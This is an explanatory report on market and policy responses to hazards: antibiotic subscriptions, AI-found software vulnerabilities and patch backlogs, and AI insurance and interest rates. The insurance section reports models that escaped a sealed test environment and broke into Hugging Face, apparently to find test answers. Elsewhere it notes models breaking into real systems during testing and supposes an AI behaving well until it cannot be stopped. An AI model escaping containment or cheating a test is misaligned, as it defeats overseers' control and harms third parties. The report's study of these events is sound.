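Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has tried buying antibiotics by subscription. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model guidance on commercial arrangements* describes a fixed annual fee that depends mainly on a drug's assessed value to the health service, not on how much of it hospitals use. A company can then earn money while doctors keep its drug in reserve, and it gains nothing by encouraging them to prescribe more.

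The government announced the scheme in 2019 and awarded two pilot contracts in 2022, for cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, at £10 million a year each. Under the expansion plans, the fee could rise to £20 million for treatments that offer particularly good value, according to National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement*.

The larger scheme has been slow to start. When NHS England (2024) invited companies to bid in August 2024, it planned for contracts to begin on 1 April 2026. In June 2026 the health minister Sharon Hodgson told Parliament that awards were likely in November and that contracts would start in the first quarter of 2027 (Hodgson (2026), in *Antimicrobials*). Marshall (2026), in *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*, confirms the year, citing a government report published in December. A 2027 start would come eight years after the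 announcement, twice as long as penicillin resistance took to appear in patients.

No one yet knows whether subscriptions lead companies to develop new antibiotics. Both pilot drugs were already on the market, and one of them, ceftazidime-avibactam, had far outsold plazomicin in the United States. The pilot therefore could not show whether the payments lead to new drugs, though it did show that a health service can buy drugs this way. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, expects the scheme to cost £1.9 billion over 16 years and wants the government to track its results carefully.

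British policy as a whole has not yet stopped resistance from rising. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) praises the subscription model but finds that an earlier five-year plan made very little progress in reducing resistant infections in people. The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) says the problem is still getting worse. This is weak evidence against subscriptions, because two contracts for existing drugs could hardly have changed national infection rates.

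Britain also buys only a few percent of the world's medicines, so its fees alone are unlikely to justify developing a drug. Other countries would have to pay too, and each is tempted to let the others do it. The European Union adopted a pharmaceutical reform on 25 November 2026, but its subscription model is voluntary. The German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) includes an appeal for Germany to put it into practice.

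Foundations pay for some of the early research, as they did for wheat and rice. In November 2026 the Novo Nordisk Foundation committed $60 million over four years to CARB-X (2026), a partnership based at Boston University that supports new ways to prevent, diagnose and treat bacterial infections.

### Drugs and viruses designed by AI

Recent work suggests that AI could make the science much faster. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used generative AI to design millions of candidate molecules. They made a few of these, and two worked in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus. Doctors cannot yet prescribe either.

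Doctors have already given a patient phages designed with AI. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, copies itself inside them and bursts them open. Each kind usually attacks only certain strains, so doctors have to find one that matches the patient's infection. *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (Bender, 2026) describes a patient whose *E. coli* had resisted both antibiotics and the available phages. The start-up Radical Numerics (2026) used its AI model Omnii-1 to design new phages, which doctors gave to the patient.

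The mixture eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed how the patient responded. The case is little evidence of how well the treatment works in people, but better evidence that researchers can now design a remedy for a particular strain after the existing ones have failed. Bacteria also evolve resistance to phages, often by changing the surface structure the virus attaches to, but researchers can then change the phage.

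Achaogen had already found its drug and won approval for it, so faster discovery would not have rescued the company. AI may reduce the amount that a company has to earn back, but the company still has to pay for clinical trials and then sell a product that doctors try not to use. Doctors don't need to hold phages made for one patient in reserve, but each design may have only one customer.

### Keeping pace

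A telephone company that has switched to optical fibre no longer has to worry about copper, but a hospital that gets a new antibiotic will eventually need another because bacteria evolve resistance. If each drug stays useful for ten years and doctors want three that work at any time, researchers must supply three new ones every decade for as long as people get infections. If heavier use shortens each drug's life to five years, they must supply six a decade. Success against an evolving hazard therefore means keeping pace with it indefinitely, and a ten-year funding gap can undo that success.

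People have managed this for eighty years partly because bacteria have no foresight. Mutations arise at random, and selection favours whatever helps a bacterium survive now. Doctors exploit this when they treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million resists the first drug and one in 100 million resists the second. An infection of a billion bacteria then contains about ten that resist each drug. If the two resistances arise independently, only one bacterium in 10 million billion resists both, so the infection almost certainly contains none.

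The method can fail if the patient takes the drugs one at a time, or if bacteria acquire several resistance genes on one loop of DNA. But unlike a human attacker, who can study a defence in advance and wait, bacteria cannot prepare for a drug still in trials or hide their resistance until a hospital depends on a treatment.

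## Software flaws found by AI: a test of adaptation in 2026

Unlike bacteria, human attackers can plan ahead, and those who break into computers can now use AI to look for weaknesses. Such attacks are the AI risk with the most visible prices. Companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their software, brokers pay far more for unreported flaws, and a firm that neglects its product may lose customers. If market responses can defeat any AI risk, they can probably defeat this one.

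A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its makers meant to prevent. For example, a photo program might set aside memory for a 100-character caption but never check the caption's length. A longer caption then overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to use to take control of the computer. A patch is a change to the program that removes the mistake, here by checking the length. It protects only the people who install it, and attackers often use old flaws against those who haven't.

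Much of the world's software contains open-source code, which anyone can read, copy and use for free. Banks, phone makers and hospitals depend on it, and volunteers maintain many of its components in their spare time.

### What a flaw is worth

Some companies pay outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting flaws privately, so that they hear about the flaws before attackers do. Google paid out more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40 percent more than the year before, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a study of the economics of AI bug-hunting.

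Governments and spyware firms buy exploits, which are working methods of breaking in through one or more flaws. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, up to $5 million for an Android one and up to $3 million for one in the Chrome browser. At those prices, a year of Google's bounties would have bought about three iPhone exploits. But bounties and broker prices aren't directly comparable, because a bounty hunter only has to show the company that something is wrong, while a broker wants a secret method that works reliably and that the victim won't notice.

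Exploit prices rose because companies such as Apple and Google had made their products harder to break into, so a high price is good news for phone owners. The public gains when usable flaws stay scarce and expensive, whereas in the copper story it gains when inventors make a scarce thing cheap. AI makes flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026. Adaptation therefore depends on defenders repairing flaws before attackers use them.

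### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws and build sophisticated exploits without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and did not put the model on general sale.

According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

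Mozilla's engineers added the AI model to their existing system for testing code, removing duplicate reports, checking patches and shipping them to users. Pesoli and colleagues describe how engineers reading the logs saw the model repeatedly try one line of attack and fail, because Mozilla had earlier redesigned that part of the browser. The redesign blocked attacks that nobody had yet thought of, which a patch for a single flaw cannot do.

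Open-source projects fixed flaws more slowly. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 of them, and the model had rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some of the 530 had not been checked because the maintainers had asked for raw reports.

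Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most of the reports were recent, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the repairs were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

### The count in November

The first two reasons should have mattered less as the months passed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's running totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. Both sets of totals cover open-source flaws of every severity, so they are larger than the figures for serious flaws alone.

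| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check and some of those will be wrong.

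VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reached a harsher verdict. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. These figures come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings individually, while the 629 is the dashboard's total. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) puts that total at 421 in September, so it rose by 208 while the ledger rose by 15. The ledger probably lags behind the repairs, but Garrity fairly complains that the two records don't match, and outsiders cannot check most of the larger figure. On either count, maintainers had patched at most one in eight of the reported flaws.

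The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Garrity recounts that Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer program built into billions of devices. One was confirmed, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Curl's maintainers later received 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine.

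Yet Anthropic's outside reviewers confirm 94 percent of the findings they check. The rates differ partly because those reviewers mainly establish whether a mistake is real, while a maintainer also asks whether an attacker could reach it. The scanner's reports were also sent to curl without human review. Maintainers also rate flaws as less severe than the AI does. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Headline counts of serious flaws found by AI are therefore probably too high, although Mozilla's 271 repairs show that many of the findings are worth acting on.

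### Why cheaper discovery left repair expensive

Pesoli and colleagues offer a cost model that helps explain the backlog. They divide the work into finding possible flaws, checking them, proving that they are dangerous, preparing repairs, and reviewing and releasing those repairs. Leaving out the proof of danger, which some repairs don't need, the cost of one accepted fix is

(finding + checking + preparing + reviewing) / (number of reports × share that are real).

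Finding software flaws has become very cheap. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview, which found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most about $417 to $833.

Checking the reports can easily cost as much. In an earlier project with Mozilla, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 proved to be vulnerabilities, so Mozilla read about five reports for each vulnerability. If an expert who costs $100 to $250 an hour spends between half an hour and two hours on each report, checking adds $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability.

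The study gives no figures for repair, but an invented example shows how much repair can matter. Suppose the computing for those 112 reports costs $10,000, labor costs $150 an hour, each report takes an hour to check, and each of the 22 vulnerabilities takes 20 hours to repair, test and release.

| Stage | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | computing | $10,000 |
| Checking | 112 × 1 hour × $150 | $16,800 |
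| Repairing and releasing | 22 × 20 hours × $150 | $66,000 |
| Total | | $92,800 |

Each fix costs about $4,200. If computing became ten times cheaper, the total cost would fall by less than 10 percent. More accurate reports would help a little more: if the AI reported only the 22 real vulnerabilities, the team would save 90 hours of checking out of 552 hours of human work.

The number of reports matters far more. A team with 50 hours a week to spare finishes those 552 hours of work in 11 weeks. If flaws become easier to find and the team receives ten times as many reports of the same quality, the work takes more than two years, during which attackers can search the same code with similar tools.

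AI can write patches as well as find flaws, so the 20 hours could fall. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these firms repairing their own code. A company can assign staff to the problem and approve the change itself, while a volunteer has to understand a stranger's patch before sending it to perhaps millions of computers, and may have only the weekend to do it.

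The bottleneck depends as much on who owns the code as on what AI can do. The person who sends a report pays for the search, but the volunteer who receives it does much of the remaining work unpaid, so part of the report's cost is an externality. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on open-source code to check their own findings and prepare the patches before contacting anyone.

### The bounty that stopped paying

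Bounty programmes show how the price signal responded. The Internet Bug Bounty used money from large software companies to reward people who found flaws in open-source projects. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80 percent going to discoveries and 20 percent to repairs. In 2026 it stopped taking new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne, which runs the programme, as saying that AI was expanding discovery and that the balance between findings and repairs needed to change.

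Node.js, a widely used system for running web services, had paid its bounties from this fund since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer project has no budget of its own for rewards. Its security team still asks researchers to report flaws and still fixes them, but no longer pays for the reports. Stenberg had already ended curl's bounty in January 2026 because the money was attracting worthless AI-generated reports.

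The pause made sense as a signal about discovery, because flaws had become easy to find and paying people to find more was a poor use of money. In a copper market, buyers would then have bid up the price of whatever was still scarce. Here, the scarce resource was the time of people who could repair the code, but the fund's donors did not offer more for it, at least at first, perhaps because a repaired Node.js is a public good. Their donations had always been small, at little more than $100,000 a year from an industry that earns hundreds of billions.

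Google owns Android and Chrome, so it benefits directly when they are safer. It kept paying for reports of flaws, and in April 2026 it changed its rewards to favour the kinds of report it found most useful. Pesoli and colleagues expect other large companies to do the same, paying less for unconfirmed reports and more for tested ones that include a patch.

### A head start of about five months

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), the policy researcher Jamie Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm to be expected from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. They distinguish it from controlling which capabilities developers build and who can use them. Their framework has three kinds of adaptation, which in this case might look as follows:

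- Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, for instance when police arrest a ransomware gang.
- Defence stops an attempted attack from doing damage, as a patch does.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. A hospital that keeps good backups can treat patients again within days.

Glasswing combined adaptation with control. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair flaws. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner coined the term "adaptation buffer" for this interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

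For cyberattacks, the buffer usually ends when a developer releases an open-weight model with the same ability. People can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot take it back. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching models that performed about equally well and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

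The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. The higher one comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as a Claude model nearly seven months older. AISI warned that these results could not be used to predict how soon an open model would match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

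An open model took about five months to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, announced a successor, GLM-5.3, in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues had tested GLM-5.3 at Anthropic and found that it too could build complete exploits by itself (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In one comparison, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). It did less well in a test by the security firm Irregular, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks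 in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

In early September, around the time the buffer ended, Anthropic's dashboard showed that 421 of more than 26,000 possible open-source flaws had been patched. Five months was longer than anyone would have had if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everybody in April, but it was far too short to clear the open-source backlog.

Individual flaws now also stay secret for less time. People who find a flaw commonly wait 90 days before publishing the details, so that users can install a patch first. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027, because different models increasingly find the same mistakes. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that somebody else finds a flaw, it has an 86 percent chance of staying unknown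 to others for three months. If the monthly chance is 30 percent, the chance of it staying unknown falls to 34 percent, and waiting mostly helps attackers who already know about the flaw.

However, a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more hours to work on fixes. Anthropic has not published some serious flaws that have already passed its old 90-day limit, and it is now giving their maintainers another 30 days. It says it will supply a patch or temporary workaround with its reports where it can.

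### Attacks, simulations and outages

Leaving aside the AI models that broke into real systems during their developers' own tests, there is little public sign so far that criminals are benefiting from AI's ability to find software flaws. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them, which it takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But successful repair would also produce a low number, because defenders usually find the flaws on such a list first, and often somebody has patched them before they are listed. For comparison, by the end of 2025 attackers had used only about 1 percent of all the flaws published that year.

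According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed in early October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This is limited evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because a month is a short time to plan and carry out a major attack, and someone who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer.

Attackers can also substitute one method for another. In Verizon's 2025 figures, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, 20 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, 22 percent with stolen passwords or other credentials, and 16 percent with phishing, in which a message tricks someone into letting the attacker in. A gang whose usual flaw has been patched can phone an employee and pretend to be the help desk. Repairing half of all flaws would therefore prevent much less than half of all break-ins.

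Companies are patching faster. By May a single release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But AI models have also quickly become better at carrying out attacks. By late May, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on networks that were fairly easy to break into. On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Its testers had built a well-secured company network with no deliberate way in, and OpenAI's two models found flaws in it themselves and took it over in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

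Unlike real companies, the simulation had no staff watching for intruders. A setup error had also given the models some extra access at the start, and the testers had turned off the models' safeguards. Even so, the result suggests that a company can do most of what security guides recommend and still be vulnerable to an AI that finds new flaws. If open models remain four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with a similar ability by about the middle of 2027.

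Hurried patching can also do damage, because a poorly tested patch may break the system it was meant to protect. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. But the US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That case illustrates why maintainers are reluctant to release patches as fast as a model can write them, though one attributed outage doesn't show that patching does more harm than good.

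The security expert Bruce Schneier has long doubted that the market will patch everything that needs it. In 2016 attackers took over huge numbers of internet-connected cameras and video recorders and used them to knock popular websites offline. Schneier argued that the market could not fix this, because the owner of a hijacked camera barely notices and its manufacturer has already been paid. He compared insecure devices to pollution, since the harm fell on websites that had no part in the sale. Cheaper bug-finding does not help much with a camera whose maker never issues a patch, or whose owner would not know how to install one.

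### Who paid for the repairs

Three of the published counts add up to about 3,000 repairs, possibly with some overlap: 2,100 by business customers in their own code, 271 in Firefox and 629 in open-source projects. The total must be higher, since most Glasswing partners have not said how many flaws they fixed. This response was quick compared with responses to earlier hazards. For example, inventors took almost four years to make half of their adjustment to higher energy prices. Flaws also can't evolve resistance to patches as bacteria do to antibiotics, so repairs last, although programmers keep adding new flaws with new code.

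About four-fifths of those repairs were in code that belonged to the organisation doing the work. Commercial self-interest explains most of them, since a company loses money and customers after a break-in. These firms gained from the repairs much as a cable maker gains from using less copper. But they learned from Anthropic's announcement and from scanning their own code, rather than from rising prices, that their software had become easier to attack in April 2026.

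Prices explain very little of the open-source work. Anthropic gave its reports away and hired security firms to check them, and maintainers mostly repaired the flaws without pay. The only price that changed noticeably for maintainers was the bounty, which fell to zero. In October Anthropic also widened access to its bug-finding models, merging its programmes for defenders into three tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). That should help with finding flaws, which was already easier than fixing them.

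Anthropic chose to provide the head start and gave up early sales of Mythos Preview to do so. It surely gained something from the publicity, and Garrity wondered from the start whether the project was mainly marketing. An open release in April would have given attackers the model when the slowest repairs had barely begun, although a defender of markets could argue that it would also have reached many more defenders. No law required the delay, so its length depends on which company reaches a dangerous capability first and how soon others catch up. Z.ai held its own model back for two weeks.

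## Insurance and bond markets: whether AI catastrophe can be priced

Software flaws have prices because companies and spyware brokers buy them. Nobody trades in AI catastrophes, but two existing markets, insurance and bonds, could in principle react to the danger of one. Insurers charge for losses that haven't happened yet, and investors who lend for thirty years have to consider what the world will be like when the loan falls due. If premiums or interest rates rose with the danger, people would get an early warning, as a cable maker does when the price of copper rises.

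### How a premium rewards caution

Suppose a warehouse has a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 million fire. The average cost is $100,000 a year, so an insurer charges somewhat more than that. Sprinklers that halve the risk save the insurer $50,000 a year. If the insurer passes most of this on as a discount, owners who can install sprinklers for $20,000 a year will do so, even if they know nothing about fire.

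Insurers have also shaped safety rules. In the CSIS paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen recounts that fire underwriters founded America's National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Most local governments adopt model safety codes like the association's, partly because insurers consider how strictly each community enforces them. Allen would like insurers to play a similar role in AI safety, with licensed private bodies checking the systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the paper.

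Insurers can set the warehouse premium because they know from records of thousands of earlier fires that the chance of a fire is 1 percent. The record of AI losses is short, and the losses vary enormously. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over a chatbot's false statement, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

Insurers also need losses to be largely independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost never see more than 140, so it can set aside $140 million to pay them. But suppose all 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and the 1 percent is the chance of a fault that hits every one of them. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but most years have no claims and about one year in 100 has $10 billion in claims. An insurer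 that had set aside $140 million would go bankrupt in such a year.

The worst-case loss also has to have a limit, because nobody can hold reserves against an unlimited one. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard conditions for insurability and found that it failed three and had trouble with five more. One failure was the size of the largest possible loss. Another was that insurers cannot see how a customer uses AI, so they cannot tell careful customers from careless ones.

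### What insurers did in 2026

Many business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common and don't mention it, so they cover AI losses by default. In July 2026 a group of insurers, brokers and AI researchers estimated that this "silent" cover, which nobody had priced, made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions that became available in January 2026. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, from general liability policies when generative AI causes them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A narrower version excludes only personal and advertising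 injury. The third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

More than 60 insurers have applied to use AI exclusions, and CSIS cites an April report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose cover because someone suing it alleges that AI was used.

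Insurers don't always use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG obtained permission but said it had no plans to act on it. By November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, was warning brokers that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most of their clients had not checked. The founder of a company that supplies evidence to underwriters told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. She has a commercial interest in that problem, but the regulatory filings are consistent with her claim.

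Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re agrees on an accuracy target with the customer and pays if the AI system falls short of it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, requires customers to pass an audit, with outside tests every quarter. This resembles the discount for sprinklers, since a company must make its system safer to get the cover. But the start-up covers at most $50 million per customer, and a competitor, Armilla, at most $25 million. OpenAI has reportedly found cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks.

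### Is a refusal a signal?

A refusal to insure could count as a very high price. A hospital that loses its cover has to pay for its own mistakes and may decide not to let AI read scans unsupervised. Allen expects many companies to treat an uninsurable activity as if it were illegal. An exclusion gives hospitals a stronger incentive to be careful than silent cover does, because under silent cover a careless hospital pays no more than a careful one and the insurer bears the loss.

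A refusal also lacks most of the information in a premium. The hospital does not learn how large its risk is or which precautions would reduce it, and it gets the same exclusion whether or not it tests its systems. The Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal that without them insurers might stop covering some customers altogether. If so, exclusions keep the rest of the insurance market working, but they do not help anyone price AI risk.

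The companies that lose cover are also mostly unable to fix the problem, because they can supervise a model or stop using it, but only its developer can retrain it. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid it over the previous twelve months, with an exception for copyright and similar claims. A hospital that pays OpenAI $200,000 a year for a model and causes $20 million of harm to patients could therefore recover at most 1 percent of that from OpenAI.

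Insurers are adding the exclusions mainly in reaction to lawsuits, so the exclusions should not be read as a forecast of catastrophe. A Gallagher study found that these lawsuits rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, and the leading types of claim it lists are about patents, copyright and privacy.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider the current worries exaggerated and expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to grow, and the result was disappointing for safety. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, checked their customers' security only superficially, and often reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks.

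### The limit on what a company can pay

Companies buy liability insurance because a court may order them to pay for harm they cause. That threat could make an AI developer treat other people's losses as its own cost, but no court can collect more than the company has.

Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares in October 2026. The company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Insurance had not even covered all of the copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too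 big*).

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. But it does illustrate the gap between investors' exposure and everyone else's, since shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares.

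*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. Suppose a company with that much money has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a death, the harm would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. The company could pay only $131 billion, so its expected payment is $131 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would therefore save society ten times what it cost, but it would save the company only 13 cents for each dollar spent. Bankruptcy would also wipe out the value of the business, so the company's real incentive to prevent a disaster is stronger than this, but it still has no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that ruins it and one a hundred times worse.

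Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed charging for some of that risk before a disaster happens. When an AI system does limited harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger.

Suppose a weakness in an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages for a small accident, the developer's expected extra payment is also $100 million. The developer can afford the $10 billion, and its incentive to fix the weakness now matches the public's expected loss.

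The method depends on small accidents being much more common than large ones. If the small accident also had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the charge would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Juries would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, though it has sometimes included potential harm in the comparison. And if an AI system behaved well until nobody could stop it, it would not cause any small accidents to charge for.

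A recent near miss shows how little a developer may currently owe. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards off. The models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. CSIS reports that they touched no customer data. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for the full record of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing for shared defences. As of early September, OpenAI had not agreed. Ordinary damages would cover the cost of the break-in, but not the greater harm that could have happened.

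Governments can also arrange insurance that private firms will not offer alone, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1957. Each plant operator carries some private cover, the whole industry shares the cost of larger accidents, and the government backs both. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants compulsory liability insurance for AI companies on this model. One industry sketch of such a scheme includes about $500 million of private cover and a shared fund in the low tens of billions. Developers would have a reason to watch each other's safety, since they would all pay for an accident. But the sums are far below the $10 trillion in the example.

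### Why both riches and ruin should raise interest rates

Bond prices could reflect the risk of an AI catastrophe even if no company could be held liable for it. In an essay first posted in January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, whether for better or worse. People who expect to be either very rich or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract money.

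The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is the expected growth of the economy. The number ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they will not live to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time.

With ρ at 1 percent, σ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent. If growth stayed at 2 percent but people expected a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, ρ would rise to about 2 percent and the real rate to about 4 percent. A lender who wants 3 percent but has only a 99 percent chance of being alive to collect it has to charge about 4 percent, because 1.03/0.99 is about 1.04.

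Chow and colleagues then put forecasts of AI into a fuller version of the formula. They assumed a 2 to 4 percent chance each year that transformative AI would arrive. If it did, they assumed a 15 percent chance that it would kill everyone and an 85 percent chance that it would bring 30 percent growth. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent without transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. They concluded that markets gave very little weight to transformative AI arriving within ten years.

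The model also suggests that interest rates are a poor warning of AI catastrophe. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI would be deadly from 0 to 100 percent, the rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. Investors therefore couldn't tell from a high rate whether to expect prosperity or extinction.

People save to prepare for disasters they could survive, which lowers interest rates. If investors feared both extinction and a severe but survivable crash, the opposite effects on rates could cancel out. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, they may save for them even though they expect to be richer.

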